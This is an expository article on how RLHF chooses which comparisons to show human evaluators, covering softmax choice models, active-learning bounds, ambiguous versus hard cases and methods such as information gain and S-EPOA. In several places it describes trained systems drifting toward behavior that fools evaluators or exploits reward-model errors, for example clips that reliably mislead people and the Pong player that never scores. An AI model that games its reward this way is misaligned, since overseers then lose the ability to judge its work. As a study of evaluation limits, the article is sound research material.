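# Informative Queries and What Human Evaluators Can Judge

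## How human judgments of behavior are used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. A person compares two samples of behavior and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to predict which behavior people will prefer, and training then pushes the system toward behavior that the reward model rates highly. Researchers scaled the method up on simulated robots and video games before it became a standard way to train chatbots.

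A query is a piece of behavior, or a pair to compare, that a person, called the evaluator, is asked to judge. Evaluators are slow and cost money, so only some of the many possible queries can be asked. An algorithm usually chooses them, sometimes just at random. It can choose queries whose answers would provide a lot of information for training the reward model, or queries that people are likely to answer correctly, but these two aims can conflict.

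Human judgments are used in training because many goals are easier to recognize than to write down. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behavior. In a video game, the game's score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt can lead to behavior that scores well but ruins the egg. Demonstrations help with some tasks, but a person can't easily demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and is shaped nothing like their own. It is much easier for them to watch two attempts and pick the better one.

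### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes in parallel in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The system being trained acted in its environment and learned to maximize the reward predicted by a reward model. An algorithm selected pairs of short clips from recordings of that behavior and sent them to an evaluator to compare. A third process fitted the reward model to all the evaluator's answers so far. New answers changed the reward model, which changed the system's behavior and so produced new clips to compare.

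The link between scores and choices is a formula, the softmax choice model:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Here R(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A, summed over its moments. Suppose R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1. Then exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, so the chance that the evaluator picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The chance depends only on the gap between the two totals, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

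Fitting the reward model means adjusting R until the predicted percentages match the answers. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if the evaluator picks B, so a surprising answer changes the scores more than an expected one.

The formula assumes that evaluators are unreliable when two clips are close in value and almost perfect when they are far apart. Real people also make mistakes when the difference is enormous, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%. Both allowances treat errors as random, so if a clip reliably fools people, the fit assigns the misleading clip the higher value.

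Much of the work in 2017 went into making clips that people could judge. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to rate each pair. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen", and before rating Atari clips they had to play the game for five minutes. Single frames worked poorly in place of clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so the team chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

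Learning from human comparisons worked well for the time. With 700 comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, and 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The Atari results were more mixed. On Qbert, a game of hopping between colored blocks, the system learned slowly but well from synthetic answers, which a program generated from the game's true reward. With 5,500 human answers, it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short Qbert clips confuse people. That is plausible, but the human result comes from a single run, and inconsistent answers from contractors could also have caused the failure.

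Preference training of language models in 2026 still relies on comparisons, but it can be done without a live human evaluator. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several answers to each prompt, had a second model pick the better of two, and updated the first model directly on those picks. Human judgments entered indirectly, through datasets such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers. These were academic experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and frontier laboratories may well use people differently.

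### Which pairs to show

Christiano and colleagues wanted to show evaluators pairs whose answer the reward model could not already predict. They trained three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the answers. For every pair they meant to show, they drew about ten candidates, and they kept the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. Suppose the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the evaluator prefers A. At least one model is then badly off, whichever answer the evaluator gives. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero and the pair is skipped, even though each prediction is uncertain. A score that an algorithm maximizes to pick the next query, such as this variance, is called an acquisition function.

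To test whether selecting pairs by disagreement helped, the team drew pairs at random instead. They ran this ablation (a test that removes one component of a method) with 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Selecting by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, which the paper's text does not name. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) interpreted the results as an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks, which leaves about a quarter where the method made no difference or did harm.

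All the labels in the ablation were synthetic, so human confusion can't explain this result, even if the pairs on which models disagree contain strange clips. Something was wrong with how the pairs were selected.

In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Clarke (2019) tested seven candidate explanations for the 2017 puzzle. One was that the 2017 team picked up to 500 pairs at once, and pairs that are each informative may all provide the same information. Another was that early in training, before the reward models have learned much, their disagreement is mostly noise. Clarke concluded that the benefit of choosing informative pairs depends on how many comparisons it takes to learn a good reward model and how often the system happens to produce informative behavior. If a few comparisons are enough, random choice is hard to improve on. The experiments used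 a pole-balancing task and a small grid world, again with synthetic labels, so they narrow down the 2017 puzzle but provide no evidence about human evaluators.

Gleave and Irving tested three rules for selecting queries, using people's comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Their algorithm could reveal 4,096 labels, each time taking the most promising of 16 random candidates. None of the rules did significantly better than random selection. The simplest rule picks the pair that the model is least sure about. They conjectured that human answers on such pairs are often split almost evenly, in which case a label teaches the model little. Choosing pairs on which models disagree should avoid this problem, but it failed too. In a separate test with known answer probabilities, the disagreement between their models tracked actual error only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.36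 at best. They suspected that models fine-tuned from the same starting model are too similar for their disagreement to be useful.

Nine years after the original ablation, the evidence that selecting comparisons works better than choosing them at random is still weak. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes a new selection method and tests it mainly on synthetic labels. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method's active version beat its random version. Oh and colleagues found negligible gains in how often the judge preferred the trained model, while selection took about 20 times as long per round. Their rule did protect one small model from the collapses in general ability that random choice sometimes caused. By contrast, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), reward models trained on selected comparisons from Anthropic's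 chat data were better at picking the best of eight answers than reward models from rival selection methods. However, some of those gains are within the margin of error, and other reward models judged the answers.

A query that looks informative can fail for two reasons. The learner may estimate badly how much it would learn, as it probably did in 2017, or the evaluator may give a bad answer even when the estimate is good. More computation can help with the first problem. The second depends on what people can see and know, which an acquisition function built only on the learner's uncertainty doesn't account for.

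### Informative, evaluable, legible, predictable

Discussions of "good" queries tend to run four properties together.

A query's informativeness is how much the answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about what people want. It depends on the learner's state as much as on the behavior being judged, so an informative pair of behaviors becomes useless once the reward model has learned from it.

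Evaluability is how likely the evaluator is to judge the query correctly with the time, view and knowledge available. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a query that is informative in principle but hard to evaluate. A self-driving car needs to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Splitting the range in half seems efficient, so the query is whether the owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1. An evaluator who could perfectly tell the speeds apart would halve the uncertainty with one answer, but a human passenger can't feel the difference. A query can also be easy to evaluate but uninformative. If the query is whether the car should merge or hit the barrier, everyone will answer correctly, and the reward model will learn nothing new.

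Legible behavior lets an observer infer the goal quickly and correctly. Predictable behavior matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, which is what "looks natural" means here. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that are close together on a table. A straight reach is predictable, but for most of the motion the arm could be heading for either cup. Swinging wide to the left makes the target clear early but looks a bit odd.

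Filtering queries for natural-looking behavior doesn't ensure that people can judge that behavior. It may discard strange cases that are easy to judge and keep ordinary ones that are hard. For example, a robot that drives backwards into a wall is highly unpredictable, but anyone can mark it down. Most readers will miss one wrong date in a fluent paragraph that looks entirely natural.

### Ambiguous cases and hard cases

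Evaluators fail to give a clear answer for two different reasons. In an ambiguous case, the evaluator has no settled preference, or no right answer exists. Someone choosing between two shades of cream for a hallway, for example, may not care which they get. In a hard case, a right answer exists, but the evaluator can't reliably find it. Someone choosing between two used cars cares a great deal but can't see that one has a rusted frame under fresh paint.

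The reward model receives only the answers, which can look identical for the paint and the cars. If buyers split evenly between the cars, the softmax formula assigns both the same reward, as it does for the two shades of cream. That is correct for the paint but badly wrong for the cars, and the error grows if the rusty car is shinier. If 70% of buyers prefer the rusty car, its fitted reward will be about 0.85 points higher than the other car's, and adding more buyers of the same kind will only make this estimate more certain.

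Researchers who study query selection often treat such answers as irreducible noise. Clarke gives the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, whose label teaches a classifier almost nothing. It makes sense to avoid ambiguous queries like this. But when a query is hard rather than ambiguous, the noise comes from the evaluator's position and could be reduced, since a mechanic with a lift would find the rust in minutes.

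The 2017 interface already contained a crude version of this distinction. Evaluators could press "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, while a "can't tell" pair was discarded. The instructions asked people to use "can't tell" only when truly confused. Discarding these pairs was a reasonable way to keep the data clean, but it meant that the reward model had no labels for the pairs people found impossible to judge and had to extrapolate to them from the rest.

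Reward models can extrapolate incorrectly. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on endlessly. Clarke points out that an error can also perpetuate itself. If an early reward model wrongly scores some behavior as bad, the system avoids that behavior, so evaluators never see clips of it and the error goes uncorrected.

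In those two examples, the missing behavior was left out by accident, because of timing or exploration. A rule that limits queries to what people can judge would leave behavior out on purpose, and that behavior might be unimportant or might be what most needs correction. The question is whether, and under what conditions, such a rule excludes the cases that matter.

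## Why the most informative questions are often the hardest to answer

In 1992 Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to train a neural network to read handwritten digits. The algorithm they used constructed its own images as queries, and a person had to label the digit in each one. The attempt failed because people gave very inconsistent answers. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7.

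The same method had worked well when a computer program supplied the answers. The algorithm in Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* starts with two examples that have different labels, so the correct label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the change, and repeats. Ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the line's length. From enough of these points, the algorithm can calculate one of the flat boundaries that the network uses to separate the labels, and then it searches for the next one. On a randomly generated problem with 200 inputs, it reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks from examples, fit only 90% of its training data after 150 hours.

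If the two examples are images of a 5 and a 7, their midpoint is a pixel-by-pixel average, a blur that nobody would write. Ten queries later, the algorithm is comparing blurs that differ by a thousandth of the distance between the two digits. A program can label all of these blurs consistently, but a person can't, and the queries get harder as the search gets closer to its target.

### Searching for a threshold

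Suppose images lie on a scale from 0, a clear 5, to 1, a clear 7, and the right label changes at some threshold in between. If every answer is correct, binary search finds the threshold to within a thousandth in about ten queries. Randomly drawn images require on the order of a thousand, because few of them land near the threshold. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives the number of queries needed for an error of ε as proportional to log(1/ε) for binary search and 1/ε for random examples.

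Inventing queries can also be far more efficient than picking them from a collection. Suppose the examples in a collection lie along a curve, and the task is to find the straight line that separates the two labels. A line can cut off any single example from the rest, so a learner limited to the collection may have to query every example to find the one with a different label. A learner that can also query points off the curve needs only about log(1/ε) queries.

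These results assume that every answer is correct. Wang and Dughmi note that researchers have often considered constructed queries impractical because the inputs can look unnatural. A realism constraint, which keeps constructed queries close to behavior that could occur, would rule out the blur. But a binary search over real handwriting would still end at sloppy digits that are hard to read.

One wrong answer can ruin a simple binary search. Suppose the threshold is at 0.45, and the evaluator mistakenly labels the first image, at 0.5, a 5. The search then moves to the upper half of the scale and never returns to the lower half, so it converges on 0.5 even if every later answer is correct.

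Better algorithms can recover from mistakes. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe one that keeps a probability for every possible position of the threshold and always queries the point with half of the probability on each side. Suppose evaluators are right 75% of the time, and one of them calls the image at 0.5 a 7. The lower half of the scale now holds 75% of the probability, so the next query is at 1/3. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will shift the probability back. The error of a close variant still shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, as long as evaluators are right 75% of the time everywhere, even next to the threshold. But the images near the threshold are blurs, and people judging them are right less often than that.

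### How quickly answers get worse

Castro and Nowak also worked out what happens when answers get worse near the threshold. Let η(x) be the probability that an evaluator calls the image at x a 7, and let θ* be the threshold, where η crosses 1/2. Their noise condition is

|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ c |x − θ*|^(κ−1)

for images near the threshold, where c is a positive constant and κ is at least 1. A matching upper limit with a larger constant stops the answers from being much better than this. If κ = 1, evaluators stay clearly better than a coin flip right up to the threshold. If κ = 2, their advantage over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to the distance. Larger values mean a wide zone in which the answers are close to random.

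Castro and Nowak expect κ = 2 to be the most common case in practice, because noise in the measurements smooths out sudden jumps. With κ = 2 and c = 1, an evaluator could be right just 60% of the time at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold, and 51% of the time at a distance of 0.01. It takes roughly 100 answers to distinguish 60% from a coin flip and roughly 10,000 to distinguish 51%. These counts assume that repeated answers are independent, so asking more people won't help if everyone makes the same mistake about an image.

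The rates are for excess error, which is how much more often the learned rule disagrees with evaluators' answers than the best possible rule would. Ignoring constants, the fastest that any method can reduce the excess error after n answers, in the worst case the condition allows, is:

- n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) if it chooses its queries, for κ above 1
- n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) if the queries are random

For κ = 2, the exponents are 2/2 = 1 and 2/3, so the error falls as 1/n with chosen queries and as n^(−2/3) with random ones. After 1,000 answers, the error is about 1/1,000 with chosen queries and 1/100 with random ones. Random queries would need about 32,000 answers to reach 1/1,000. Choosing queries still helps a lot, but much less than with perfect answers, where 20 queries would bring the error below one in a million.

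| κ | Error with chosen queries | Error with random queries | Ratio of the errors after 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(−1.5) | n^(−0.75) | 178 |
| 2 | n^(−1) | n^(−0.67) | 10 |
| 3 | n^(−0.75) | n^(−0.6) | 2.8 |
| 5 | n^(−0.63) | n^(−0.56) | 1.6 |

As κ increases further, both rates approach n^(−1/2) and the advantage of choosing which questions to ask disappears. If answers are nearly random over a wide zone, an algorithm can learn almost nothing from them about what to ask next.

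The softmax formula for comparing two clips is also a case of κ = 2. Its threshold is a reward gap of zero, and a small gap raises the probability of choosing the better clip above 50% by about a quarter of the gap. With a gap of 0.1, evaluators pick the better clip 52.5% of the time, and it takes around 1,600 answers to be fairly confident which one they prefer. Yet *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends querying near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Its goal is to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair, and it assumes that no pair is exactly tied, so only near-ties remain to be learned once the easy pairs are settled. If the goal is only to train a system that gives good answers, though, getting a near-tie wrong does little harm.

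In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared rules for picking which two answers to judge. Rules that looked for a large predicted difference in quality did better than a rule that picked the most uncertain pair. The datasets they produced matched or beat those built without active selection, with as little as a sixth of the labels. However, a language model did the judging, so human confusion can't explain the result. Melikidze and colleagues' explanation is that a clear difference between two answers provides a good signal for fine-tuning, regardless of the uncertainty.

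### Exact ties

Exact ties, where both labels are equally good, create a further problem for active learning. In *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022) study problems with such ties in some regions, assuming that label probabilities change smoothly from one example to the next but not that the boundary has any particular form. If the examples are also spread almost evenly, no method of choosing queries can beat the rate that random queries achieve.

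Active learning saves queries because it stops querying a region once the answer there is clear. If evaluators split 90 to 10, a few answers are enough. The algorithm should also stop in a region where they split exactly 50 to 50, because either label will do. But it can't easily distinguish that region from one with a split of 50.5 to 49.5, where one label is slightly better, so it keeps querying both regions. Ambiguous cases therefore use up answers that could have gone to cases where one label is better.

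These limits depend on the setting. Kpotufe and colleagues find that choosing queries still improves on the worst-case rate for random queries if examples are spread unevenly, because an algorithm can query parts of the boundary that random examples would rarely reach. Even when examples are spread evenly, choosing queries may save a constant fraction of them. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proves that choosing queries helps for every fixed class of rules, even if no rule in the class fits all the answers. The leading term in the number of queries is multiplied by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate, so the savings are large when that rule is wrong 1% of the time and modest when it is wrong 40% of the time. This result doesn't contradict Kpotufe and colleagues, who don't limit the learner to a fixed class of rules.

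### Letting people say "I don't know"

In response to the failure with digits, Angluin and colleagues defined a query to which a person may answer "I don't know". Any other answer must be correct, and asking again doesn't help because the person always gives the same response. The model covers the worst case by letting an adversary choose which queries go unanswered, up to some limit. In the basic version, the learner's final rule may classify the unanswered cases arbitrarily but must be right about all others.

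Missing answers sometimes do little harm. When the rule to learn is that certain features, out of a list of 20, must all be present, Angluin and colleagues show that 221 queries are enough even if ten go unanswered. They also construct a much worse example, which is like looking for a prize in one box in a warehouse with 1,024 shelves of 11 boxes each. Ten yes-or-no questions identify the shelf, and ten more find the box. If the first ten all get "I don't know", the learner may need 11,263 queries instead of 20. Few real problems are this extreme, but the example shows that the unanswered questions can be the ones the rest of the search depends on.

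A refusal to answer can be useful. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies evaluators who abstain more often the closer a case is to the threshold. Its algorithm repeatedly queries three points, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the range it is searching. If evaluators answer significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, the threshold must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm can discard the lowest quarter of the range without using the content of the answers.

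Counting abstentions can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to locate the threshold. Suppose that both the chance of getting an answer and the answer's advantage over a coin flip grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, locating the threshold to within 0.01 takes about 100 queries by counting abstentions, compared with about a million using only the labels. Christiano and colleagues discarded their "can't tell" pairs, along with any information of this kind.

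If people abstain equally often throughout the region around the threshold, their abstentions don't help locate it. The algorithm of Yan and colleagues then has to rely on the noisy labels, which takes more queries. The savings also depend on people noticing that they don't know. An evaluator who misses a wrong date in a fluent paragraph will approve the paragraph instead of abstaining. Even an honest "I don't know" doesn't show whether the case is ambiguous or hard. The "About Equal" answer in some robot studies is more specific, since it reports a tie.

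### Whether unanswerable cases matter

Angluin and colleagues justify classifying unanswered cases arbitrarily by saying that these cases form the borderline of a concept, so their classification is "irrelevant or meaningless". If a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it shouldn't matter how the network classifies it. This is convincing for the blur because nobody wrote it, so there is no intended digit to recover.

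A smudged digit on a check can look exactly like the blur, but the person who wrote the check meant either a 5 or a 7, and a bank that picks one arbitrarily will pay the wrong amount about half the time. An evaluator who sees only the image will say "I don't know" in both cases and can't tell which one has a right answer. The argument is sound for ambiguous cases, which have no right answer, but in hard cases it wrongly treats the evaluator's inability to tell as evidence that there isn't one.

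The same confusion can affect how researchers measure progress. Mistakes close to the threshold add almost nothing to excess error, because even the best rule disagrees with nearly half of the answers there. For κ = 2, excess error is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the learned threshold and the one where answers split evenly, so an excess error of 1/10,000 corresponds to a distance of about 1/100. If the images in that gap are ambiguous, 1/10,000 is the right measure of the damage. If they are smudged checks, the bank misreads about 1% of all the images, a hundred times the excess error.

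Even this calculation assumes that most evaluators are right on each side of the true threshold. If people tend to read a certain kind of smudged 7 as a 5, their answers split evenly at the wrong place. An active learner will then quickly converge on the wrong threshold and make most of its queries there instead of near the true one.

Angluin and colleagues also analyze a stricter version, in which the final rule has to be right about the unanswered cases too. This isn't much harder. Whenever the learner proposes a rule that gets one of these cases wrong, it receives the case back with the correct label and starts again, so the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of unanswered queries. But someone has to know the correct label. A bank might learn it when a customer complains, after the money has gone. In many hard cases, nobody will notice the error, so nobody will complain.

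Unanswerable cases might also not matter because they hardly ever occur. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, allow wrong answers near the boundary but assume that real examples never come from there. Baum and Lang trained a network to tell whether a string of 200 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It found only 46 of the 200 boundaries that define the task, yet it was right 99.7% of the time, because the missing boundaries mattered only for strings with unusually many or few ones. Random strings almost always have about 100.

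Rare mistakes in the reward model matter in RLHF because training pushes the system toward whatever the reward model rates highly, including rare behavior with a mistakenly high score. They would matter little if the cases met in use came from the same source as the training cases. Similarly, a boundary that almost never matters for random strings would matter a great deal if something were searching for strings that the network gets wrong.

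A learner can leave doubtful cases unclassified instead of classifying them arbitrarily. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, let the classifier abstain for a penalty slightly lower than that of a random guess. The number of labels it needs then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), without any assumption about how noisy the answers are near the boundary. It abstains only where answers are close to evenly split, and it avoids using queries on such cases. This is much better for the bank, which can set the check aside and phone the customer. But this kind of abstention depends on evaluators disagreeing. If 70% of buyers prefer the car with the rusted frame, the classifier will recommend that car rather than abstain.

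## Choosing questions that people can answer

An algorithm can try to correct for unreliable answers after it receives them, or it can avoid asking the questions that produce them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) takes the second approach. In the paper's example, a robot that clears plates from a kitchen table has to learn how its owner wants it to move. The robot shows the owner two possible movements, called trajectories, and the owner picks the better one.

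The method describes each trajectory by a few measured features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and assumes that the owner's reward is a weighted sum of them. The right weights are unknown, so the algorithm keeps many hypotheses about what the owner wants, each a candidate set of weights with a probability. Every answer raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers that of the others.

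### Why identical options can look like the best question

In 2019, volume removal was a popular rule for choosing the next query. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. The results add up to less than 1, and the difference is the volume removed. The algorithm chooses the query with the largest expected volume removed.

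For a choice between A and B, let p be the chance that the owner picks A, averaged over all the hypotheses. If the owner picks A, the total falls from 1 to p, which removes 1 − p. If the owner picks B, the answer removes p. The expected volume removed is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

Now suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice. Every hypothesis gives each copy a 50% chance of being chosen, so p = 1/2 and the query gets the highest possible score, even though the answer can't teach the robot anything.

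Volume removal still worked well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to failures in the search for the best query. The search often gets stuck before it reaches the true optimum, a pair of identical trajectories, and the query it settles on can be more informative than that pair.

Even when the two trajectories differ, they can be too similar to judge, as with the merging car. If the robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second, and every speed is equally likely to be the owner's favorite, volume removal has the robot ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s.

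### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer given the person's true reward)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice that goes one way 95% of the time has 0.29 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

H(answer) is the algorithm's uncertainty about which option the owner will pick. Some of that uncertainty exists because the algorithm doesn't know what the owner wants, and an answer can reduce this part. The rest comes from the owner's hesitation and mistakes, and would remain even if the algorithm knew the true reward. The subtracted term measures this remainder, averaged over the hypotheses. The difference is the number of bits the answer is expected to provide about the reward.

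Suppose the owner is equally likely to want the robot to move at 3 m/s or 7 m/s. If the query is a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, both kinds of owner pick each speed half the time. The answer has 1 bit of entropy, but all of it would remain even if the true reward were known, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the choice is between 3 and 7 m/s, both kinds of owner pick the speed they prefer 95% of the time. The two answers are still equally likely overall, so the entropy is again 1 bit. But only 0.29 bits would remain if the true reward were known, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

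| Query | Owner who likes 3 m/s picks the first option | Owner who likes 7 m/s picks the first option | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 3 or 7 m/s | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Miss a glass or knock it over | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 bits |

Volume removal uses only the average prediction, which is 50% for both speed queries, so it scores them equally. Information gain is high only if each hypothesis makes a confident prediction and the predictions differ. It takes about as much computation as volume removal.

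### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users. The tasks included driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with an arm modeled on the Fetch robot. For each task, they simulated 100 users, each with a random set of feature weights and answers that followed the softmax formula. The algorithm chose its queries from 500,000 random pairs.

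Information gain recovered the users' weights faster than volume removal on every task. It also produced fewer wrong answers, especially early in learning. But it reduced wrong answers only slightly compared with random pairs. Much of its advantage in ease of answering therefore came from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects.

The user studies had 15 participants for the simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 for the physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced each one. Participants rated how easy each choice was after making it, and they rated the information gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options in those questions apart. At the end of those two tasks, participants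 compared two trajectories, one optimized for each method's learned reward, and on average they preferred the one from information gain.

These studies are good evidence that the method improves on volume removal. They don't show whether it beats random questions, because participants weren't asked any. The ease ratings also measure how confident people felt, not whether they answered correctly. The rewards were the participants' own preferences, so there were no known correct answers to check against.

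### "About Equal" answers

People may also make fewer mistakes if they don't have to pick a side. Bıyık and colleagues modeled an "About Equal" answer by adding a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can notice. The chance of picking A is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

The chance of picking B has the same form with A and B swapped, and "About Equal" gets the remaining probability. If δ = 1 and A is better by one point, the person picks A 50% of the time, "About Equal" 38% and B 12%. Without the "About Equal" option, the person would wrongly pick B 27% of the time.

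Simulated users made fewer mistakes when they could say "About Equal", and the algorithm learned faster from their answers. Discarding the "About Equal" answers slowed learning on three of the four tasks, so these answers provide information. Participants in the user studies always had to pick a preferred option, so this part of the method was not tested with people.

People disagree about what counts as a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of chatbot answers, and in 63% of the disagreements one person called a tie where another preferred one answer. This suggests that δ varies from person to person. Bıyık and colleagues also ran a simulation where each user had a different δ that the algorithm didn't know, and the extra option still helped.

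### When to stop asking

Answering questions takes people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues gave each query a penalty in the same units as information. The algorithm stops once even the best query's penalty exceeds the information it is expected to provide. For example, it should stop if the best available query has a penalty of 0.10 bits and is expected to provide 0.08 bits.

The proof depends on answers overlapping in what they reveal, so a planned series of questions can't be expected to provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if asked now. If no single question provides enough information to outweigh the penalty for asking it, no such series does either. In simulations, the stopping rule ended the questioning at close to the best time, though the team had first tuned the penalty on other simulated users.

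The rule measures only how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. If the owner hates noise but no feature measures noise, every hypothesis makes the same prediction about the answer to a question about noise, so that question has an information gain of zero. The algorithm may then stop early, with high confidence in an incomplete description of what the owner wants.

### Differences that people can't see

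Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify easy questions only as well as it models the person. It uses the softmax formula, in which a question is hard only if the two options are close in reward. The method can therefore classify a hard question as easy when the options differ greatly in reward but look almost the same.

Suppose a robot can use a secure grip or a quicker one that drops one plate in ten. The two hypotheses are that its owner cares more about the plates or about speed. An owner who cares more about the plates would strongly prefer the secure grip, so the model predicts a correct answer 95% of the time and an information gain of 0.71 bits. But most demonstrations of the quick grip end without an accident, so even this owner sees both plates arrive safely, one of them sooner, and picks the quick grip.

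The algorithm treats this answer as strong evidence that the owner cares more about speed, raising the probability from 50% to 95%. A second answer like it raises the probability to 99.7%. The rule selected the question because it looked easy, and the assumption that it is easy also makes the wrong answer more damaging.

The information gain formula works with any model of the person, so it isn't at fault. If the model predicted that owners can't judge the grips from one demonstration, the query would score zero. Bıyık and colleagues suggest learning a separate model for each user. But to learn when a person is wrong rather than just inconsistent, the algorithm needs the right answers from another source.

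### Testing what makes clips hard to compare

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find it harder to compare clips whose rewards are close. It used simulated walking and running robots, for which a formula gives the true reward. Labelers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and picked the better one, with 60 pairs for each size of reward difference. As the difference shrank, their choices matched the formula less often.

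This supports the softmax model, but only on average and for goals that are easy to see. The labelers were researchers who knew the tasks and had instructions explaining what counted as good, such as standing upright and moving fast. A viewer can see both in a short clip. The test would probably have missed differences like the one between the two grips, because tasks like these contain few of them.

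Mu and colleagues also explain why choosing pairs on which reward models disagree tends to produce near-ties. Errors of the same size cause much more disagreement when the clips are almost equal. Suppose two models each misjudge the reward gap between two clips, A and B, by one point, in opposite directions. If the true gap is zero, one predicts a 27% chance that the evaluator picks A and the other predicts 73%. If A's true reward is four points higher, they predict 95% and 99%.

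Information gain has the same tendency. If the two models in this example are equally likely to be right, the near-tie offers 0.16 bits of information and the clear pair only 0.01. Information gain therefore favors easy questions only while the hypotheses still disagree about large differences. Once those disagreements are settled, most of the remaining information comes from close comparisons, where answers are noisiest. This fits the simulations, in which information gain reduced wrong answers mainly at the start.

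S-EPOA counteracts this by favoring pairs that differ in quality. The robot first practices without any reward until it has learned a range of distinct behaviors, called skills. The algorithm then scores each pair as

(1 + difference in estimated performance) × (1 + disagreement)

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A near-tie with maximum disagreement scores 1 × 2 = 2. A pair with a performance difference of 0.8 and disagreement of 0.5 scores 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7, so the algorithm chooses it instead.

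To test the score, Mu and colleagues used a simulated evaluator that answered at random whenever two trajectories were close in total reward. On a task with a running cheetah robot, this evaluator could tell the options apart in 48% of S-EPOA's queries, compared with 33% when the algorithm selected queries by disagreement alone. On a four-legged walking task, the figures were 38% and 36%. Human labels also matched the true reward more often for S-EPOA's queries.

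However, S-EPOA also learned faster when the simulated evaluator never made mistakes, so some of its advantage is unrelated to human error. Its robots practiced for 500,000 to 1 million steps before training, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE, a rival method. The score also relies on performance estimates from the current reward model, so if that model wrongly rates two behaviors as equally good, the algorithm becomes less likely to select them for a query.

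### Learning from skipped questions

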